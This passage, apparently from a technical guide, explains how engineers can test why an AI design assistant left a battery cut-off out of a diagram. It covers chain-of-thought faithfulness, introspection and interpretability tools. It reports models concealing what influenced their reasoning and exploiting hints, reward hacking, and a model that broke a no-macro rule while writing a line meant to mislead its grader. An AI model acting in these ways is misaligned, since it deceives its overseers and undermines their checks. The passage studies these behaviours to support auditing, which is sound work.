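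Image search looks for similar pictures instead of exact phrases. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and software finds the training pictures whose lists are closest to that of the generated image. If one of those pictures is nearly identical to the generated image, the generative model may well have copied it. A weaker resemblance, such as between two bicycles, could come from hundreds of training pictures of similar bicycles.

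Influence can be estimated for images too, and Barez and colleagues mention versions of TRAK for diffusion models. But these models build an image over many steps, and one training image might affect the outline early while another affects the texture later. A single score would hide this difference. The accuracy figures above come from text and can't be assumed to hold for images or meshes.

A studio that fine-tuned an image model on its own sketches can trace an output much more easily, because it can search the whole fine-tuning set. To test whether a sketch influenced a picture, the studio can remove the sketch, retrain the model and generate the picture again from the same random noise. It should repeat this a few times, because training also involves chance. The studio still can't find out what the model learned before fine-tuning.

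For generated geometry, engineers should compare the finished shapes, because two very different CAD scripts can build the same bracket. Software can line up two meshes, pick thousands of points on each surface and measure the distance from each point to the other surface. An average distance of 0.3 mm between the firm's battery case and a competitor's would be suspiciously close on a case 300 mm long, but both cases may have to hold the same cells and fit the same frame. EU design law doesn't protect features that a product's technical function alone dictates, so the firm should compare the surfaces its designers were free to shape.

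### What a firm can check without the weights or training data

A firm that rents a model can still test whether a document supports an answer and whether the model used it. For the 45 °C limit, the assistant can copy the sentence from the datasheet, and an ordinary program can check that the stored passage contains it word for word. An engineer then has to read the sentence in context to check that it is about charging and not storage.

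To test whether the model used the retrieved passages, the engineer should change 45 to a believable number such as 43 everywhere in them, including the titles, and rerun the prompt several times. Abbas and colleagues at first left the old values in the titles, which roughly doubled their estimate of how often models answered from memory. The requirements list needs the same edit if it contains the limit. Some models may detect the change. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included both values and an objection to the source. Such an objection shows that the model processed the passage, and it might also alert the engineer to a real mistake in a datasheet.

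Deleting a document is easier, and *ProvenAI* (2026) does this to see whether the answer or its citations change. But the answer may stay the same even if the model used the document, as in the example with requirement 17. The engineer can also ask the question with no documents. If the model still answers 45 °C, it can produce the number without the datasheet, but that alone doesn't prove it didn't use the datasheet for the original answer.

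If the assistant searches the web, its generation record has to include the pages it found. *CITECHOICE* (2026) kept such a record for a GPT-5.4 search agent so that its searches could be replayed.

The firm has fewer options for training data. It can search public collections of web text, but a match shows only that the text was available, not that the provider trained on it. It can ask the provider to search for a specific document and answer in writing. It could also switch to a model with published training data, such as OLMo, but it would have to give up the most capable models. If the worry is a registered design, the firm can instead search the design register before it makes the battery case.

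## Explanations that models give of themselves

The engineer's quickest option is to ask the assistant why it left out the cut-off. The engineer can also read the chain of thought the model wrote before it drew the diagram, if the provider shows it. The model generated both the answer and the chain of thought, and neither has to match the process that produced the diagram.

### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

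A chain of thought can affect the answer, because each token goes back into the network. If the model writes "requirement 17 needs a guard", that sentence makes a guard more likely to appear in the diagram. But the network also carries information forward in activations that never become text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways the written reasoning can mislead its reader. The prompt may already have determined the answer, so the text only justifies it. The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or the choice and order of the words may carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see.

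A reason given on request is less closely tied to the diagram, because the model finished the diagram before it began to write the reason. The model can still draw on its activations from earlier in the conversation, but it need not. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers such reasons unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and warns that models may give coherent but misleading ones, partly because they tend to agree with the user. An engineer who asks "Was it the old specification?" may get a yes whatever the cause was. Some products also delete the chain of thought before the next question, so the model has no written reasoning to consult.

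There may be little reason for a model's design choice. Suppose a guard had a 60% chance of appearing in a design, but the software happened to draw a different token and the guard was left out. Chance is then a large part of the true explanation, but a model asked for a reason will probably offer a design argument.

### Planted hints

Researchers can check a model's stated reason only if they know the real one, so they often supply the real one themselves. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Models that had learned in training to exploit the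 hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. A hint was counted as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of added text. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate had little to do with model size, as two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

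The higher numbers don't prove that newer models are more honest. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition, and the hosted model may have changed. A second grading method, which used keywords and a panel of three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For hints that cited an expert's opinion, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but differences between hints within one study are more informative:

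| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it | Similar influence on a design assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | An earlier draft in the same conversation |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | A remark about what the chief engineer prefers |
| The file's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | A leftover field in a retrieved document |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | A test that the design has to pass |
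| Someone took this answer from a stolen key | 79.4% | A competitor's leaked specification |

The influences that models acknowledged least often are common in design work, where engineers revise drafts and pass on their colleagues' opinions. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The specification of an older battery looks helpful, so a model that followed it and left out the same limit might well not mention having used it.

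Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, while the final answer mentioned it in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested models with 3 to 8 billion weights, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to a genuine argument for the suggested answer, and the reasoning might report that argument correctly. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, but an engineer who wants to correct the old specification still needs the reasoning to mention that specification. In Young's study, each model also answered each version of a question only once, so some answers may have changed by chance.

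The leading commercial models are harder for outsiders to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reveals less about the model's behaviour than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote almost none. In one test on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so in this test the answers were a better guide to its influence than the reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic also still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less in the more powerful ones. No leading developer publishes a set of tests that covers all three kinds of unfaithful reasoning.

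### Reasons that help predict behaviour

Planted hints are useful for catching omissions, but a reason can leave something out and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two details. They made one prediction with the explanation and one without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

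gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure. The explanations contained information that helped the predictors, but most of the predictors' errors remained. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for part of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, but even a perfect predictor of its usual answers would have reached only 77.8%.

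Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations help only because they are sensible, whoever wrote them. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and the gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. They interpret this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is consistent but small. For Claude 4.5, other models' explanations provided more than nine-tenths of the benefit, with a gain of 28.0% compared with 30.2% for its own.

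Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors wrongly predicted the model's next answer after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but when the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men.

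These were yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, and Mayne and colleagues note that nobody has settled how to extend the method to free text, let alone diagrams. An earlier paper, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. A firm that wants to rely on its assistant's explanations should therefore test them on the kind of diagram it uses.

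### Reports on internal states

Other research tests whether a model can report anything about its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed the activations directly, so that the right answer was known. To get a list of numbers representing the concept of dust, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added these numbers to the activations while the model answered a question about whether it detected an "injected thought".

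A trial succeeded if the model answered yes and identified the concept before writing the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. It often denied detecting anything, and its text became incoherent when the injection was too strong.

The controls rule out some simple explanations. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one. To test whether the injection just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey repeated it with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the number of yes answers did not rise. Injecting random numbers instead of a concept produced reports only at much higher strength, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

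Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's report on its internal state to be genuine. The report must be accurate, it must change when the state changes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own output. Fourth, it must come from an internal representation of the state, not just from a tendency to write a certain word. Lindsey's experiments did not show this fourth condition directly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed while changing the hidden states, and concluded that models do process information about their own state before answering. *Latent Introspection* (2026) makes the more modest claim that a concept injected into Qwen-32B persists and that later steps of the computation use it. In its control questions, where the answer was always yes or always no, the injection changed the answers by less than 0.2 percentage points.

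In another experiment, closer to the engineer's question, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, not just on the text. Still, the cause of a missing cut-off is likely to be much less distinct than a single strong concept, and even with such a concept the best models failed four times out of five. Lindsey also warns that the models may have made up the details they added to correct reports.

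### When a task forces a model to write

Written reasoning is most informative when the model could not have done the task without it. A language model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and an ordinary model can send a result from the top layer back to the bottom layer only by writing a token and reading it. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the layers can perform, some of its intermediate results must therefore pass through the text.

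A network needs less depth for steps that don't depend on each other, because it can do them at the same time. To add eight numbers, it can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair, which takes three rounds instead of seven. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another between two points that people can read. For Google's Gemma 3 models, this is at most 4,490 operations with 1 billion weights and 11,662 with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations for the smaller model. These are upper limits, and a model may have to write out intermediate steps after far fewer operations.

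Suppose an engineer asks for the battery's temperature after an hour of charging, calculated second by second, where each temperature sets the current for the next second. The calculation takes 3,600 steps in a fixed order. Unless the model runs a program, it will probably have to write down intermediate temperatures, which an engineer can check. But the model can compare 40 requirements with a diagram largely in parallel, so it may decide whether to draw one guard for requirement 17 without any written reasoning. A chain of thought that never mentions the cut-off is therefore weak evidence about why the cut-off is missing.

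Models can do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, Astra could still do far more than earlier models, including tasks that required it to give a number immediately. OpenAI also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which suggest that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Network depth has not grown nearly as much. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth limits what a model can do without writing, but earlier models apparently stayed much further below that limit.

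### What users can see

A firm that runs a model with downloadable weights can read the whole chain of thought. Providers of the leading closed models generally withhold the raw text and show customers at most a summary. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for this. Citing Anthropic, they say other developers could train their own models on the reasoning. Citing OpenAI, they say the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Some developers have shared raw reasoning with outside evaluators such as the non-profit METR, under agreed terms, but a bicycle maker is unlikely to get the same access.

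A summary of a model's reasoning takes the engineer one step further from the cause of its output. A 100-token summary of 2,000 tokens of reasoning may well omit the one sentence about an old specification. The raw reasoning can also be hard to follow, which is presumably why OpenAI added plain-language interpretations when it published some of its agents' reasoning in an incident report.

The maker of the diagram assistant or the rider's app may hide even the summary and show only a short reason generated for the user.

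### What written reasoning costs

Written reasoning can greatly improve accuracy on problems with several steps. In the 2022 experiments that made the method popular, Google's PaLM model solved about 18% of a set of school maths problems when it answered directly and 57% when it wrote out its steps first. Newer models can solve more of these simple problems without writing out steps, so the gain on them is probably smaller now.

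The models in Young's study wrote a median of 827 to 3,818 tokens of reasoning per question. At 100 tokens per second, that takes 8 to 38 seconds, and customers usually pay for those tokens even if they can't see them. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better answers. The model that wrote the most, OLMo-3-7B-Think, was the least accurate at 67.7%, while MiniMax-M2.5 wrote the least and got 86.8% right. The two models differ in size and training, so this comparison doesn't establish that shorter reasoning is better.

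Asking for an explanation can also lower a model's performance, according to studies cited in *From Plausible to Actionable*. An engineer can avoid this by getting the diagram first and asking for reasons in a separate message, but the model then gives those reasons after the fact.

Developers can train a model to write reasoning that others can follow, but rewarding clarity competes with rewarding correct answers and may reduce accuracy. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a method intended to avoid this loss. One model writes part of its reasoning, and several other models, called listeners, try to continue it to an answer. The first model is rewarded when the listeners can follow its reasoning, and separate training keeps its answers correct. The method improved both accuracy and how often the model acknowledged hints,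 but both gains disappeared when there was only one listener. Training Qwen3-14B for faithfulness alone raised its readability score by an average of 1.5 points, while training it for correct answers alone lowered the score by 2.1.

Ordinary training for correct answers may make reasoning less useful as an explanation without any visible loss of quality. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which such training reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. Training that rewards or penalises what the reasoning text says can also make that text less honest.

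### Reasoning in vectors

A model could avoid much of this writing by passing its activations directly to the next step. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that still writes tokens but also feeds the top layer's activations back into the bottom layer with each one. Intermediate results can stay in the vector, so the model has less need to write them down. According to the paper, this feedback adds no overhead when the model is in use. If it let a model write 1,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the user would wait 10 seconds less at 100 tokens per second.

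Passing vectors from step to step instead of writing text makes the saving possible, but it weakens the argument for trusting written reasoning. An ordinary model with 60 layers can do only 60 layers of work in sequence before it must write something. If it can pass vectors along for 1,000 steps, it can do up to 60,000 layers of work in sequence without a readable result. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of ordinary models has grown slowly in recent years and will probably continue to do so, but that designs that pass vectors along could increase it greatly. They want developers to report this depth, which engineers can calculate from a design before training begins.

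*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examined a model that produces text by diffusion, refining many tokens over several steps, and found that the model kept most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning. Davies and Bearman know of no leading commercial model that has been confirmed to reason in vectors rather than text. Press reports suggested that Astra reuses its layers in a loop, which would let it do more computation per token without writing it out, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

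### Testing the assistant's answer about the cut-off

If the assistant explains, as before, that it left the cut-off to the battery's hardware, the engineer can test that explanation without access to the weights.

The engineer's first check is to reload the saved conversation ten times and ask the same neutral question each time: "Why does the diagram have no transition for requirement 17?" If the answers cite the hardware four times, a wish for simplicity three times and an unclear requirement three times, the engineer has no reason to believe any one of them. Ten identical answers would be more encouraging, but a model can repeat a wrong reason consistently.

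Next, the engineer can ask about an omission that the assistant never made. The original diagram includes a transition that ends charging when the charger is unplugged. The engineer deletes that transition from the saved conversation, if the interface allows edits, and asks why the assistant left it out. A good answer would be that the transition should be there. If the assistant instead confidently defends the omission as a design choice in 15 of 20 such trials, its argument about the hardware deserves little weight.

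The hardware explanation also makes a prediction: if the battery had no protection circuit, the assistant would draw the cut-off. The engineer can add the sentence "This battery has no circuit to protect it from high temperatures" to the requirements and have the assistant draw the diagram again. But this sentence might work simply as a reminder about temperature. The engineer therefore needs a second version that says the battery does have such a circuit. Some possible results from 20 runs of each version are:

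| Cut-off drawn with no circuit | Cut-off drawn with a circuit | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | The hardware explanation has strong support |
| 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | The sentence acted as a reminder |
| 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The hardware explanation is probably wrong |

Even the first result shows only that the assistant responds to hardware when the prompt mentions it. If the original prompt did not mention a circuit, the old specification may still have caused the omission. The engineer should test that separately by adding a limit to that specification.

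The firm can test whether the explanation is useful beyond this one diagram by running the prediction test from requirement R2 with a third group. This group gets an explanation from a different model that saw only the requirements and the diagram. Suppose the engineers predict correctly for 24 of 40 new diagrams without an explanation and for 32 with the assistant's explanation. By Mayne and colleagues' formula, the gain is (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.40, or 50%. If the third group predicts correctly for 31, the assistant's explanation adds almost nothing to what the other model could have guessed.

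If the firm can read the chain of thought, it should look for requirement 17 there. A planned guard at 45 °C in the reasoning would contradict the hardware explanation and suggest that the model dropped the guard while drawing. If the firm also runs the model itself, it can insert a sentence such as "Charging must stop above 45 °C" into the reasoning and let the model continue. Suppose the 45 °C cut-off then appears in 18 of 20 diagrams, compared with 2 of 20 when the inserted sentence is about something else. That would show that the written reasoning influences the diagram, so a program that checks the reasoning for missing requirements before the model starts drawing might prevent some omissions.

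## Explanations read from a model's internal workings

Much of a model's calculation happens in its activations and never becomes text. A firm that runs the model itself can record the activations, but interpreting them is harder. Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, updates a list of 4,096 numbers for each token at each of its 36 layers, so a 2,000-token prompt produces about 295 million numbers.

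Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn the numbers inside a model into statements about what the model was doing. Their main methods work on a finished model and don't change its weights, so the model loses no capability. These methods do require computing power and expert time.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a larger model's activations. Suppose the bicycle firm runs its own diagram assistant and wants to know whether the temperature limit in requirement 17 was still present when the model began to draw the Charging state. An engineer collects a few hundred prompts, half of them with a temperature limit, and records the activation x at that point in each. Training then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that make

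p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

close to 1 for prompts with a limit and close to 0 for the rest. Here w·x means multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding up the results. If w·x + b is 2, the probe puts the chance of a temperature limit at 88%. A still simpler version, which *The Story So Far* calls the "dumbest possible technique", just averages the activations from many prompts about a concept and looks for that average elsewhere.

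Probes take little compute. This one needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while Qwen3-8B needs about 16 billion, so a firm could leave it on all the time. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when an agent games its test instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in such results.

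The weakness of probes is that they may detect information the model holds but doesn't use. Barez and colleagues note that researchers found many kinds of information in activations between 2016 and 2019, and they warn readers to think carefully about what its presence proves. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, it has mostly memorised its examples.

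Another check is to delete the information and see whether the output changes:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

After this edit, w·x′ is zero for every prompt, so this probe can no longer tell the prompts apart. Suppose the model draws the cut-off in 18 of 20 runs without the edit, in 5 of 20 with it, and in 18 of 20 after an equally large edit in a random direction. The model was then very probably using the information the first edit removed.

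### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the engineer has to guess the relevant concept in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder lists the concepts that seem to be active, including ones nobody thought to look for.

Researchers developed it because single neurons seemed unreadable. In an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition: a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them again. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

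f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

If x has 4,096 numbers, f might have 65,536, of which perhaps 50 are above zero for any one token. Each column of W₂ is the pattern that one feature adds to the activation. Training chooses the two tables of weights W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily training penalises it. Suppose a simple description of an activation has an error of 4 and strengths that add up to 10. A more detailed one has an error of 1 and strengths that add up to 30. With λ at 0.1 the totals are 5 and 4, so training favours the detailed description. With λ at 0.5 they are 9 and 16, so it favours the simple one. Researchers also fix the length of each column of W₂, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making f tiny and W₂ huge.

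The features have no names, so a person or another language model labels a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. A label such as "temperature limit" is therefore a guess based on those examples.

The reconstruction always loses something, and *Methodological disaster zone* points out that the push for sparsity guarantees this, since an autoencoder free to use every feature could simply copy its input and explain nothing. Researchers can measure the loss by feeding x̂ into the rest of the model in place of x. When OpenAI did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The original model runs unchanged in normal use, so its performance doesn't suffer, but the test shows how much of its ability the named features left out. A concept as rare as the charging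 limit for one firm's battery might well be missing from them.

Even the features that an autoencoder finds can mislead:

- Features can split. A small autoencoder may have one temperature feature, and a larger one may have separate features for weather, cooking and component limits. Neither list is obviously the model's own.
- One feature can absorb another. If "45 °C" has its own feature, training can lower the penalty by folding the general idea of a temperature limit into it. The general feature then stays at zero for requirement 17, and an engineer who searches for it would wrongly conclude that the model ignored the limit.
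- Features can change from one training run to the next. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and only about 30% of the features matched.

More training would not necessarily fix the last problem. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that even a perfect reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't determine the features uniquely. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish the resulting features from those found in trained networks.

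A feature that looks meaningful may also have little effect on the output. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether GPT-2's preferred verb form could be changed by copying the strengths of five features from a prompt that called for the other form. Across 512 prompts and three training runs, this never worked with features from a standard autoencoder, which did no better than random features. Two alternatives worked in 9% and 7% of cases. GPT-2 is old and small, but subject-verb agreement is also much simpler than a safety limit.

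### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't explain how the model got from one to another. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes methods that find the variables in a calculation from methods that find the algorithm, and sparse autoencoders find only variables. Attribution graphs are an attempt to find the algorithm.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. Researchers train a transcoder for each block, which is like a sparse autoencoder except that it predicts the block's output from the block's input. They then replace the blocks with the transcoders to get a replacement model built from labelled features. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) also replaces the attention parts of GPT-2.

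For a given prompt, the software usually keeps the attention pattern of the original model. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then a simple product:

effect of i on j = a(i) × (d(i) · e(j))

Here a(i) is the strength of feature i, d(i) is the pattern it adds, and e(j) is the pattern that feature j responds to. If a(i) is 3 and d(i)·e(j) is 0.4, feature i contributes 1.2 to feature j. The software draws the features as dots and the effects as arrows, then removes the weak ones. It also adds a dot for each error, the part of a block's output that the transcoder did not predict. These dots have no label, so a path through one explains little.

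*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that matters to anyone who connects a language model to engineering software. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the attribution graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while Claude was reading the problem, before it called the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. When Claude wrote its answer, it drew on both, but more strongly on the result it had worked out itself than on the tool's output.

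Here the model gave the right answer despite the tool's error. If a design assistant did the same with a stress calculation, an engineer would see a call to the finite-element program in the generation record and assume the reported stress came from it. Comparing the reported stress with the program's output would reveal the mismatch without interpretability research. The graph also shows why they differ, which helps the firm decide whether to expect the same problem elsewhere.

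The published examples are cases where the method worked. When Anthropic introduced it in 2025, its researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. For one smaller research model, the replacement model without error corrections chose the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. Understanding one graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

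An omission like the missing cut-off adds a difficulty, because a graph explains a token that the model wrote. The engineer would have to find where the guard should have started and trace why its opening bracket scored lower than the token the model chose. If the model never drew a transition for overheating, there may be no single place to look.

### Can single neurons replace learned features?

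Several papers from late 2026 question whether researchers need a second network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons of early image networks. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity its "poles", and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs turn out to have grown from one another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

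If Cammarata is right, engineers could inspect the model's own parts and avoid the reconstruction errors and unstable features of a learned substitute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already traced calculations through neurons after finding that a calculation can be described with as few neurons as autoencoder features. Goodfire's companion paper to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how well written descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

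Shone and Dunlap (2026), in Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpret a neuron by what it adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are still spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a person can make sense of them.

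However, being able to read individual neurons doesn't make the whole model readable. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised blocks of one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. No engineer can read 286,000 descriptions to find out why one guard is missing, so somebody still has to choose the few that matter. A small rise in average error may also hide the loss of rare but important behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) observes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether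 these results hold for those laboratories' closed models.

### Translating activations into sentences

Features and neurons give an engineer labels to interpret. A natural language autoencoder produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two more copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both for reducing

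‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

If the reconstructor can recover the activation from a description, the description should contain much of what was in the activation. The formula doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text even as their scores kept improving. The researchers therefore first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

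These descriptions have helped find faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, but used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader. A design assistant that filled in row 17 of the traceability matrix without drawing the cut-off would be doing something similar, and its written reasoning might not mention it.

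The descriptions also make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found general themes more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens more reliable than isolated ones. An engineer can check a claim about the prompt against the prompt, but has no comparable way to check a claim about what the model was "thinking". In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims by rewarding accuracy during a short final stage of training. When they rewarded accuracy throughout, the descriptions became vague.

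For the engineer, the more serious problem is that a description of a model's activations often doesn't reveal what caused the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection in its title, and two experiments support it. In one, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with the right answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used a description of its activations to decide whether the mark had misled it. Performance on this task stopped improving after 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the researchers' design changes helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

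*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's activations help predict which prompt edits will change its behaviour. None of the three tools tested improved on reading the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising how to use them. For claims that turned out to be true, the natural language autoencoder had explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. If a tool's explanation of the assistant's activations mentioned an older battery, the engineer would have a plausible cause, but would still have to edit the old specification and rerun the prompt to check it.

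Some systems answer specific questions instead. *LatentQA* trains a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers, so an engineer could ask, "Does the model expect a hardware cut-off?" But the question can suggest an answer. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests of similar systems, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%, and the systems sometimes produced confident but fabricated answers.

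Reading everything is also slow. Describing every token of a 2,000-token transcript, at 300 tokens per description, takes 600,000 tokens, or 100 minutes at 100 tokens per second. Training a system takes much more compute, but a firm that has fine-tuned an open model may not need to train its own. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an existing system usually keeps working on lightly fine-tuned copies, with a noticeable loss only for the largest model tested. Reusing it avoids training a new one for each copy, which would take more compute than the audit itself, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

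### What a claim about internals has to show

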